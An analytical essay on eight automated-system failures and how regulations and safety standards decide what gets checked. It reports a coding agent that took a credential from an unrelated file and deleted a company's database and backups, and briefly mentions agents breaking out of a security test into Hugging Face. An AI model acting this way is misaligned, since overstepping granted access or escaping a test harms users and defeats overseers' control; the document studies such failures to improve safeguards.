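The SEC warned in its order on Knight that speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event", which fairly describes both Knight and CrowdStrike. But the slow cases were not milder. Hackers got into about one Instagram account every three minutes for six weeks, slowly enough that a single employee could have looked at every reset. Robodebt lasted for years.

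How long a failure lasted seems to depend more on who it harmed than on how fast it happened. Knight was losing its own money and stopped within the hour. Crane noticed the deletion in under ten minutes because his own product had failed. CrowdStrike was crashing the computers of airlines and banks. When the harm fell on benefit claimants or Instagram users, the organisation responsible carried on for weeks or years. The people affected often knew quickly that something was wrong, but they had to find somebody who could stop the system.

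Eight cases are too few to establish this. A crash is also much easier to recognise than a wrong decision, which may be why the quick cases were quick. The Instagram thefts are some evidence for the first explanation, because a changed password locks an owner out as obviously as a computer crash does, and Meta still took 44 days.

In every case except Knight's, where the firm paid for nearly all of the harm, most of it fell on people who had no part in the decision. Crane wrote that the PocketOS failure "cascaded down to people who had no idea any of it was possible". That case is mixed, because the rental firms had chosen PocketOS but had no say in its use of Cursor or in where it kept its backups.

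### What the checks would have cost

After a failure, someone can nearly always name a check that would have prevented it, so it proves little that all eight cases lacked one. A better test is whether anyone could have justified adding the check beforehand.

HMRC could evidently have afforded to check pay records before suspending anyone's payments. It expected its travel-data scheme to bring in about £14 for every £1 spent, according to the National Audit Office, while the government usually asks for at least £3 from work against fraud and error. On forecast savings of £366 million over five years, a 14-to-1 return implies a cost of about £26 million, so HMRC could have spent another £96 million and still met the minimum. But it lacked experienced staff that autumn, and checking would have meant waiting for them.

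Staff time also mattered in Australia, where the agency stopped asking employers for payslips, and at the NEH, where nobody opened the applications. The hurry at the NEH was partly invented. Fox told the acting chairman that he and Cavanaugh were "getting pressure from the top". McMahon recounts Cavanaugh's later testimony that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

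Meta is a weaker example than it first appears, because its layoffs cannot have caused the bans on the 5.5 million accounts it later restored. Those restorations date from early 2025. The Next Web reports that Meta announced in March 2026 that it would give AI more of the work of judging accounts and appeals, and that months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done that work.

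In the remaining cases, there is no sign that anyone dropped a check to save labour. Knight had never required a second technician to look at the router's servers, CrowdStrike trusted its validator, and Meta attributed the failure of Instagram's address check to a bug. A bigger staff might well have made the same oversights.

### Wanted and unwanted harm

DOGE wanted to cancel the grants, while nobody at PocketOS wanted to delete the database. This difference matters because most technical safeguards are designed for an operator who would stop if they could see what was happening.

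Abdelwahab describes Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast", which works very well against accidents. The NEH also had a slow process for notifying grantees. It bypassed that process, stating in the cancellation letters that following it was "not possible" because of exceptional circumstances. Railway's delay would survive a similar attempt to bypass it only because the agent cannot switch it off. When the operator wants the harm, someone else has to be able to stop it, and at the NEH that was a judge.

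HMRC and the Australian government fall in between. Both wanted to stop payments or recover money, and neither meant to penalize people who owed nothing. But both counted the savings in their plans, which gave officials a reason to read a high number of actions as success. Alarms are less useful in these cases, because officials may see a rise in suspensions as good news.

### What AI added

A model's mistake clearly caused only one of the eight failures, the deletion at PocketOS. ChatGPT's answers contributed to some of the grant cancellations, though most of the grants would probably have been cancelled anyway, and models probably made many of Meta's wrongful bans. Robodebt and the CrowdStrike crash, arguably the most harmful cases in the table, didn't require a model. So the central mechanism, a small change that carries a lot of power, doesn't depend on AI.

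One thing AI added was initiative. Knight's router and CrowdStrike's sensor followed code paths that people had written, and an engineer who read the code closely enough could have found the harmful one in advance. Cursor's agent took a key from an unrelated file and wrote a command that nobody at PocketOS had planned. So a company can't work out what an agent might do by listing the connections it meant to give the agent.

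Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), which announced the delay on deletions, claims more broadly, "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." The first sentence overstates human caution, judging by the Railway customer who had already wiped the wrong volume, apparently without an agent.

The other addition is vagueness. A fixed rule has to be exact, so critics could test Robodebt's averaging by hand, and one worked example showed that the method was wrong for anyone with uneven earnings. Fox never had to define DEI, and showing that ChatGPT was wrong about the plastics industry grant didn't show whether it was wrong about any other grant.

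### Undoing it

People recovered most of the money and data lost in these cases, with Knight as the main exception, but they could not get back a year of research leave or undo a stranger's reading of a private message.

Undoing the action usually took far more work than the action itself, and somebody else often did that work. DOGE's use of ChatGPT cost a few cents, and the opinion that voided the grant cancellations is 143 pages long, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). HMRC's staff suspended benefits in batches, and each family then gathered its own bank statements. CrowdStrike's customers sent technicians to computers that one file had crashed. An organisation that counts only its own work will therefore tend to think its mistakes are easier to reverse than they are.

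### A random sample of software failures

All of this rests on eight cases, and the best check on them comes from a study of ordinary software with no AI involved. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures from the projects' public bug reports, had two people examine each, and reproduced 73 of them.

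"Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures" classed 48 of the failures it studied as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data. This is closer to "ruinous" than to mass harm. In 92% of these failures, the software detected and signalled a survivable error, but the code for handling it did the wrong thing. Bad error handling contributed to only 25% of the milder failures.

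In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error handler ignored the error, shut everything down for a minor one, or contained a programmer's note to finish the handler later. One such note helped to take down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In another 23%, running the handler once in a test would have exposed the fault. Simple testing could therefore have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures. With only 48 cases, the margin of error on that figure is roughly 14 percentage points either way.

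One failure in the study looks a lot like a confused deputy. A single computer with faulty memory misread nearly every block of data it opened and reported each one to the central server as corrupt. The data was intact, but the server had the authority to mark blocks as unrecoverable for every user, and it did so based on that one computer's reports without checking them.

Hindsight is a problem here as well, since any error handler looks careless once it has caused an outage. Yuan and colleagues partly addressed this by building an automatic checker for the three most common mistakes and running it on nine systems. It reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers had confirmed or fixed 143 of these by publication. The developers already used bug-finding tools, so this is fairly strong evidence that careful projects leave small, dull pieces of code unexamined.

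In the same study, a configuration change was among the events needed to trigger 23% of all the failures. Only 30% of those changes were mistakes. Most were valid settings that switched on a rarely used feature, much as CrowdStrike's rule was the first to use the 21st value. The 23% figure may be too low, because users tend to report bad settings on discussion forums, which the researchers did not search. Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) similarly attributes 31% of the outages that Google reviewed between 2010 and 2017 to configuration changes, compared with 37% to new software.

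These results support part of the suspicion about safety attention, since the damage in big, well-tested projects often comes from a small, neglected part. They do not show that small projects are more dangerous than big ones, because all five systems were big.

### The integrations that did no harm

The eight cases became known because they went wrong, and nobody counts the integrations that work. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in their own sample, which leaves out the many errors that software caught and handled correctly.

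All eight changes were also small, so these cases cannot show whether small changes are riskier than large ones. Large efforts go wrong too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a heavily engineered security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

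To see why the missing count matters, suppose that companies run a million small integrations, of which 100 do serious harm in a year, and 1,000 large AI projects, of which ten do. Small integrations then account for 91% of the harmful cases, but each is 100 times less likely to do serious harm. An inspector with time for 1,000 inspections should spend them all on the large projects, because that would find all ten dangerous ones, while inspecting 1,000 small integrations at random would probably find none.

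Now suppose that only 10,000 of the small integrations can stop a payment, close an account or delete data, and that these include 90 of the 100 harmful ones. Inspecting a thousand of them would find nine harmful ones on average, nearly as many as among the large projects. So even if thin wrappers caused most of the harm, that alone would not justify inspecting them in general. Giving them more attention makes sense only if someone can identify the ones with dangerous authority.

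The nearest thing to a real count, Anthropic's sample of tool calls, covers one company's customers and counts actions, not integrations.

Databases of AI incidents are little help with this. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has fields for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm, the business function and the system's task, but none for the system's size, cost or permissions. A model wrote the entry's text, which misreports Crane's 30-hour wait for an answer as a 30-hour outage. The entry also misclassifies PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, as a real estate company.

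The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1219*, on the Meta bans, describes the harm and gives experts' guess at the cause. The same database's *Railway API* page sorts the parties to the PocketOS deletion by role and lists PocketOS and Crane as deployers. Researchers could use such entries to study who gets hurt. To compare simple systems with complex ones, they would have to go back to the original reports and often guess how complex each system was.

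A field for an integration's authority would be more useful than one for its size, and probably easier to fill in. Press accounts of the PocketOS deletion described what the token could do, but nobody outside the company knows how much work went into the setup around it.

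## What triggers a safety check for an AI system today

Incident databases don't record how much power a failed system had, and few AI rules depend on it either. Most depend on the amount of computation used to build a model, the technique behind the software, or what the software is used for. Companies' own reviews tend to depend on how big a change looks. If safety attention follows engineering effort, these triggers should catch large models and projects and miss integrations that take little work. One test is to apply each rule to the eight cases as though it had been in force at the time and had covered both companies and governments.

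### Computing power

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for models on the makers of the largest ones. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion calculations) matches the most advanced models and carries "systemic risk", meaning possible harm to health, safety or society across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the maker must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The maker may contest the classification, and the Commission may also apply it to a smaller model. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since 2 August 2026.

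A company that builds on someone else's model usually has none of these duties. The European Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model only if modifying the original took more than a third of the computation used to train it, and even then the company has to document only its changes.

A thin wrapper modifies nothing. Suppose the marketplace employee went further and fine-tuned a model, which means training it a little more on the marketplace's own data. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. With a trillion parameters and three passes over the 20,000 rows, that comes to

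3 × 6 million tokens × 6 × 10^12 ≈ 10^20 operations

A third of 10^25 is about 30,000 times as much.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state. The CrowdStrike update probably did well over a billion dollars of damage, the scale of loss the law is meant to prevent, but no model above the threshold was involved.

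Congress has not passed an equivalent. In early December 2026 the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If it had been law, it might have given the car rental firms a claim against Anthropic over the PocketOS deletion.

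Existing compute rules would not have helped those firms. Claude Opus 4.6 and the model behind ChatGPT in 2025 were very probably above the EU's threshold, so their makers would have had duties under its rules, but nobody else in the eight cases would have. Testing whether Claude can help build a weapon also doesn't reveal that PocketOS left a powerful token in a file. Legislators chose these thresholds to find models with dangerous abilities, and training computation is a rough indicator that regulators can measure. These rules deliberately focus on models that took more computation to train.

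### Technique

The AI Act applies to software only if it is an "AI system", and the definition depends largely on technique. The software must have some independence from people and must "infer" how to produce its output, usually because it learned from data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude programs that only follow fixed rules written by people, tools that sort and filter databases, and very simple predictors, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

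Robodebt's averaging worked almost exactly like the temperature example, HMRC's match was a filter, and Knight's router and CrowdStrike's rule file followed instructions that people had written, so none of the four would count as AI systems. A law limited to AI systems would have missed Robodebt, arguably the worst of the eight cases for the individuals involved.

The line between AI and other software is unclear. The European Commission counts expert systems as AI, including those that work by "sorting, searching, matching, chaining", and a determined lawyer might argue that HMRC's match is one of them. But it excludes systems that use machine learning if a basic statistical rule could perform as well. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, describes such explanations as strange, and the council hopes regulators will use better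 judgement. They can, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning.

This definition excludes the simplest software, but it does not track how much effort a system took to build. It clearly covers the ten-line marketplace script, because the model the script calls learned from data, but not Robodebt, which a government spent years building and defending. Meeting the definition also means little by itself, because the European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

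### Use

Most systems that face heavy requirements are on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which applies regardless of computing power or development effort. The list includes hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement, and AI that public authorities use to grant, cut or reclaim essential benefits. A script written in an afternoon to rank job applicants is covered just as a large commercial system is, and its provider must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and allow for human oversight.

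None of those requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It also exempts systems already in use on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore install the applicant script in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and never have to comply. It is unclear whether replacing the model with a newer one would count as a significant change.

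The EU list covers none of the eight cases. Child Benefit and Robodebt match the listed use exactly, but they aren't AI systems. The cases that involve AI aren't listed uses. Humanities grants are probably not "essential" benefits, and the list doesn't include banning accounts, resetting passwords or editing code.

The United States has a similar rule for its federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, sets minimum checks for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on things such as people's rights, safety or access to government services. Agencies must test such AI before using it, have someone outside the project review an impact assessment, get a named person to sign for the risk, monitor the results and offer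 appeals to a human. These requirements apply even when a person makes the final decision.

OMB also told agencies that no system is "too simple" to qualify as covered AI because it lacks technical complexity, for example because it has few parameters or little training data. This contradicts the claim that systems get more scrutiny when they take more effort to build. But OMB excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so its requirements would not have covered Robodebt either, even though its list of uses presumed high-impact includes deciding whether someone still qualifies for a benefit.

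Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making closes this gap. It has bound most federal departments since 2020 and covers any technology, explicitly including rule-based systems, that assists or replaces an official's judgement in a decision about a person. Before using one, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, a long questionnaire that produces a score from one to four. Higher scores bring stricter checks, such as outside review and a human final decision. The department must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. Under this rule, HMRC would have had to update its assessment when the Home Office's search grew from one year to five.

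| Case | Compute thresholds | EU high-risk list | US "high-impact" rule | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEH grants | Only ChatGPT's maker | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Child Benefit | No | Listed use, but not AI | Listed use, but not AI | Yes |
| Robodebt | No | Listed use, but not AI | Listed use, but not AI | Yes |
| Meta account bans | No | No | Yes, as a limit on speech | Yes |
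| Instagram recovery | At most the model's maker | No | Arguably | Arguably |
| PocketOS | Only Claude's maker | No | Probably not | No |
| Knight Capital | No | No | No | No |
| CrowdStrike | No | No | No | No |

The Instagram entries are doubtful because OMB applies its requirements only to the parts of a system that use or rely on AI, and Meta blames the thefts on "a separate code path". Testers who concentrated on the chatbot could have missed the fault and passed the chatbot.

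No column applies to the bottom three cases because none of them involved a decision about a person. Use-based rules mostly target unfair decisions and are poorly suited to software that breaks something. Knight did fall under the SEC's market access rule, whose trigger was the ability to send orders to an exchange.

Two older European laws have their own triggers. Data protection law lets people contest a decision that software alone makes about them, whatever the technique, if the effect is legal or similarly significant. It would cover the marketplace script wherever the frozen seller is an individual. It would probably not cover Child Benefit, since HMRC says staff suspended each payment by hand. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services and pay for outside audits. That covers Facebook and Instagram,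 and Meta has been under these duties since 2023, so they were in force throughout the wrongful bans. The European Union has now also given the Commission supervision of AI built into such platforms, citing their "reach".

### Whether agencies apply the American rule

The NEH case shows how little a good trigger can achieve by itself. When Fox ran his prompt, the Biden administration's OMB memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* was still in force, and it already required checks on AI affecting people's rights. He and Cavanaugh evidently did none of them. OMB replaced it with its new memo on 3 April 2025, the day after most of the cancellation letters went out.

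They might have replied that the memo did not apply, because ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step". The current wording leaves room for the same reply. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and labeled 12% of them high-impact, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* from FedScoop, a news site on government technology. Another 110 uses, about one for every four that kept the label, were in a category presumed high-impact, but the agencies decided they were not, in many cases because the AI wasn't the "principal basis" of a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the "principal basis" test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, would ask only whether the AI is part of the decision process, which is easier to answer.

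Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. But the Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and the Justice Department and Homeland Security were among those that had posted no update.

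The Energy Department also removed the label from two tools at a national laboratory. One was Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building custom chatbots and agents with little or no code, which makes thin wrappers easy to produce. Removing the label is defensible, since a general tool has no impact until somebody uses it for something. But each agent an employee builds with it then needs its own assessment, and somebody has to think of doing one.

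OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list AI even when it is embedded in another system or comes from a supplier. Effort may matter again at this step, because a large project has a contract and a manager who can fill in the entry, while Fox had only a chat window and a spreadsheet. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. An inventory entry for the chatbot doesn't record what each employee asks it.

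The evidence for this is thin, because nobody has sorted the missed assessments by project size. Some small tools do get listed. FedScoop reports that the health department's inventory includes two tools for finding grants and job descriptions that conflict with the President's DEI orders, which is much the same task Fox gave ChatGPT. That inventory is public, whereas ChatGPT's role at the NEH came out in a lawsuit.

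The claim therefore fits compute thresholds well but fits use-based rules, as written, badly. If nobody applies a use-based rule to a quick prompt, the gap is the same as if the rule exempted it. The remedy is different, though, because agencies need a way to notice such prompts, and rewriting the threshold would not help.

### The size of a change

How closely a company reviews a change often depends on how large or new the change seems. This was the case with CrowdStrike's rule files and, in government, with HMRC's pay-record check.

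In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments it makes before changing its products. Human reviewers had previously considered whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread false claims. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision listing the risks and what the team had to do about them before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems, but NPR reported that it was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

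Automating the review of small changes isn't necessarily a step backwards. Human reviewers have little time and tend to skip minor updates or approve them with little scrutiny, while an automated process can check them all. But the automated decision depends on what the team writes in the questionnaire. The Instagram recovery tool illustrates this weakness, although Meta has not disclosed how it reviewed the tool. A team answering honestly would have written that the tool sent password links only to the address on the account, because that was the intention. The code did something else, so the questionnaire would have described a safe product, and a human reading it would not have spotted the problem either. Sending the tool a request with the wrong address would have exposed the fault.

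OMB has a better definition of a big change. It calls a modification significant if it alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading, and it includes changes to the conditions of use. Moving HMRC's check from before a suspension to after it would easily have met that definition, since the pilot's results no longer described the scheme. If HMRC had been subject to such a rule, it would have needed a new assessment.

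### What safety researchers study

Researchers' attention may matter as much as regulators', because it determines which failures anyone knows how to test for. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that attention in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six leading American universities. With a language model's help, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted them into eight topics. They divided credit for joint papers among the authors' institutions.

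Company safety research concentrated on alignment (training a model to behave as its makers intend) and testing, and most of the testing happened before release. The researchers used two language models to review the testing papers and found that only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with AI in real use.

The most quoted figure from Strauss and colleagues is that just 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers, which makes the neglect look worse than it is. Strauss and colleagues also give the percentage of papers in each area that concern safety, from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. Those percentages imply roughly 110 safety papers on the listed areas, or about a sixth of all safety papers counted the same way. That share is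 still modest for areas where wrong answers hurt people.

The keyword search behind those numbers was also rough. It counted a paper as medical if the title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it would miss one that mentioned only patients or diagnosis. No search term covered permissions, deleted data, welfare benefits or account bans, so the search could easily have missed papers on failures like those in these eight cases.

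Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. A simpler explanation is that researchers study what they have access to. Anyone can test a model, but only the company that sells it sees the logs of what customers do with it, and those logs could be used against the company in court. Studying models also helps make small integrations safer, since a model that makes fewer mistakes improves every wrapper that calls it.

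The study's discussion of API access is its most relevant part for thin wrappers. Much of the protection in a product like ChatGPT may be missing when a programmer calls the same model directly, and safety then becomes the programmer's job. Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many programmers add their own protections or how well these work. They also complained that Anthropic's tool for studying conversations covered users of its app but not businesses that use the API.

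Anthropic's 2026 sample of tool calls partly addresses that complaint because it covers customers' agents, but it doesn't cover the wider systems those agents act on. There seems to be no newer count on the scale of the 2025 study, so it's unclear whether the balance of research has shifted since agents became common.

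## Safety standards that set checks by possible harm, and the objections

Engineers who build weapons and aircraft decide how closely to check software by asking what would happen if it failed. The American military does this under the standard MIL-STD-882E, and the aviation industry under DO-178C. Neither standard bases the amount of checking on computing power or on how long the software took to write, so a small program can still need close checking.

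### Severity and control in the military standard

For most equipment, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of MIL-STD-882E, combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability. Software gets different treatment, because engineers can rarely estimate from past data how likely a single function is to fail. In place of probability they use the degree of control that the software has. (GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* lists a September 2023 edition as the current one. The figures here are from 2012.)

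Severity has four categories. A catastrophic accident could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. A critical accident could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal accident could cause at least one lost work day or a loss of at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible.

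Control has five categories. Autonomous software acts without anyone being able to step in. Semi-autonomous software also acts on its own, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to intervene. "Redundant fault tolerant" software issues commands that someone or something else has to complete, and there are independent backups. Influential software only gives people information for their decisions. Software in the last category has no effect on safety.

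Engineers then look up an index from 1 to 5:

| Control | Catastrophic ($10 million or more) | Critical ($1 million to $10 million) | Marginal ($100,000 to $1 million) | Negligible (under $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 5 requires no safety work, and index 4 requires tests aimed at safety. Index 3 requires in-depth tests and an analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

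The marketplace script is autonomous because it freezes payouts without waiting for anyone. With 20,000 sellers it does $99,000 of lasting harm, which is negligible by the military's scale, and gets index 4. With two million sellers the same ten lines do $9.9 million of harm and get index 1. If the script only wrote its answers in a spreadsheet column for someone to consider, it would be influential and would get index 4 even with two million sellers.

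If a project skips the work required for index 1, the project manager must record a high risk, then either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. A representative of the people exposed must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. HMRC had no such step when it moved its employment check, and parents had no representative at the workshop.

### Software levels in aviation

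DO-178C has five levels, based on what a failure would do to the aircraft and the people in it. According to Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?*, a level A failure could destroy the aircraft and kill people, a level B failure could cause serious or fatal injuries, and a level C failure would significantly reduce the safety margin or add to the crew's workload. Level D covers minor effects and level E covers none. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, the level comes from a safety assessment of the whole system, "not from the software itself".

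Each level has a list of objectives, such as testing the code against its requirements. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) counts 71 for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. In *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA, the American aviation regulator, advises satisfying all the objectives for the assigned level. For some objectives, the person who checks the code can't be the person who wrote it. Moving from level D to level C adds 36 objectives, while moving from C to A adds only nine, so the number of objectives depends heavily on whether somebody classifies a failure as minor.

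Unlike some engineering bodies, NASA considers effort when it classifies its software. Two of its five criteria are the software's complexity and how much the agency has invested in it. A cheap script could rank lower on both, though NASA also considers how much people depend on the system.

Commercial flying has become much safer since the first version of DO-178 appeared in the early 1980s. Engines, radar and pilot training improved over the same decades, so the accident record can't show how much of the gain came from checking software.

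The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, exposed the method's weakest point, its reliance on an accurate harm rating. An automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would quickly counter it. During development, Boeing also let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as first planned. The software met its specification, so checking the code against it more thoroughly would not have caught the problem. Someone needed to question the rating, and to review it again when Boeing expanded MCAS's control.

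### Three failures under the military scheme

The military wrote its standard to prevent accidents that injure people or damage equipment, so applying it to grants and Instagram accounts extends it somewhat beyond its original purpose. By default, it counts only injury, environmental damage and financial loss. A project that wanted to count lost privacy would need formal approval for a modified table.

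| Case | Severity by money | Control | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants prompt | Catastrophic: over $100 million | Influential on paper, much higher in practice | 3 on paper, 1 in practice |
| Recovery assistant | Marginal by known losses, possibly catastrophic | Autonomous | 3, or 1 |
| Coding agent | Unclear, perhaps marginal | Autonomous | 3, or 1 if the loss could reach $1 million |

The grants prompt counts as catastrophic only if the cancelled money is treated as a loss to the grantees, and DOGE would have called it a saving. On paper, ChatGPT only informed two officials, which gives index 3. A team analyzing requirements at that level would have started by asking what "relate at all to DEI" meant. In practice, a flag always led to cancellation and nobody independent checked the answers, which puts the software in one of the top two control categories. Both give index 1. A team that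 relies on a human reviewer to lower its index should find out whether the reviewer ever disagrees with the software, perhaps by planting some wrong answers.

The index also depends on whether an official rates each decision or the whole run. A single $60,000 fellowship is a negligible loss, so an official who rated one decision at a time would have assigned index 4 to a run that cancelled hundreds of grants.

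For the recovery assistant, the only public estimate of the money at stake is the hackers' claim that their stolen usernames were worth more than half a million dollars. That makes the harm marginal and the index 3. But the standard rates the harm that could happen, and an average loss of $500 across the 20,225 accounts would come to just over $10 million, which is catastrophic. At either level of harm, the index would require in-depth safety testing, which ought to include a request with the wrong email address. The index would also apply to the whole password reset, including the "separate code path" that Meta blames.

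The PocketOS case fits these standards worst. The company is small, and its collapse might have cost less than $1 million, which counts as marginal. On the same scale, a $90,000 loss that closes a family's shop is negligible. Testing the agent on routine jobs would probably have missed the problem, since the agent usually wouldn't need to guess. An analysis of the architecture could have found the problem, but only if somebody had listed every credential the agent could read and what each one allowed.

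The most useful part of the standard for this case is its ranking of remedies. A design that removes the hazard ranks first, followed by a design that makes an accident rarer or milder, devices that interrupt an accident, warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. The Department of Defense advises against relying only on that last group when the hazard is critical or catastrophic. Crane's written rules for the agent belong in that group, because a prompt that forbids destructive commands is in effect a sign. So does the documentation's caution that the call would "permanently delete the volume and all its data", which a Railway employee quoted to antjanlaban, another customer who had deleted the wrong volume. Railway's later 48-hour delay belongs near the top, since it reduces the harm from the loss of a database to a short outage.

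### Adapting the standards to AI agents

AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* says that the military's safety process must now cover hazards from AI and autonomy. That requirement is hard to meet. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) collected 240 testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them about the system being tested, and traced how agents break each one. Aviation has a similar problem with machine learning. A joint committee has worked on a companion standard since 2019, and in August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

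Several proposals from 2026 keep the basic grid and change the axes. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) rates each use of a language model by its autonomy (on four levels) and by the impact of a wrong output. Nagaraj and Lee use three axes for financial agents: how many steps the agent takes between human checks, whether people can recover from what it does, and how far a failure could spread. An agent that sends irreversible payments therefore falls in a different tier from one that drafts memos, even if both use the same model.

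Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, sort problems in running agents using the military's four severity names, but redefine them. They define "catastrophic" as a failure that compromises the integrity of the overall process, with no mention of deaths or dollars. This suits an accounting firm, but it leaves out what happens to people outside the firm, the question that makes the original scale useful.

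Two ideas in this work seem especially worth copying. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives the status U to agents without evidence of reliability. Whoever runs one has to fix it, suspend it or formally accept a high risk, so missing evidence can't be treated as a good result. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes recording what an agent can do without a human and comparing the record across releases, because a dangerous change often shows up in the settings before it causes an incident. HMRC's moved check and the licence given to Tymshare's compiler were changes of that kind.

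### Four questions for a new integration

Nobody will run a full military analysis on a ten-line script, but its author can answer a few questions in five minutes.

- What can it do without anyone agreeing? The answer should come from what the key permits, whatever the script is for.
- How many people, accounts or machines can it affect before someone stops it?
- How soon would somebody with the power to stop it notice a fault?
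- Who can undo a wrong action, how fast, and what stays lost?

The answers fill in most of the harm formula. The share of wrong actions is missing on purpose, because the author doesn't know it yet and will probably guess too low. Assuming that every action is wrong gives an upper limit:

worst case ≈ N × h × (1 − r)

For the marketplace script, the worst case is 20,000 sellers times $100 of lasting harm, or $2 million. If an alarm led someone to stop the script after 17 minutes, N would be 10,200 and the worst case about $1 million. With the cap of 20 freezes, the worst case is $2,000.

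A company could then apply its existing spending limits. An employee who needs a director's signature to spend $2 million should need one to run a script that could cost other people $2 million. If the script could cost them only $2,000, the employee's manager could approve it. Usually the script's author will prefer to add the cap, which is the best outcome because it makes the script safer without a review.

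The PocketOS case shows why the first answer needs checking. Crane could have honestly answered that his token managed web domains. He would have discovered his mistake only by checking a list of the token's actual permissions or trying the token on a test copy.

The questions don't cover every harm. A dollar total obscures the loss of one seller's shop and doesn't count a stranger reading private messages, so the author should also describe the worst outcome for one person. Reviewing integrations one at a time also misses faults they share. Ten lenders using the same model could each get an acceptable answer and together leave 100,000 people unable to borrow.

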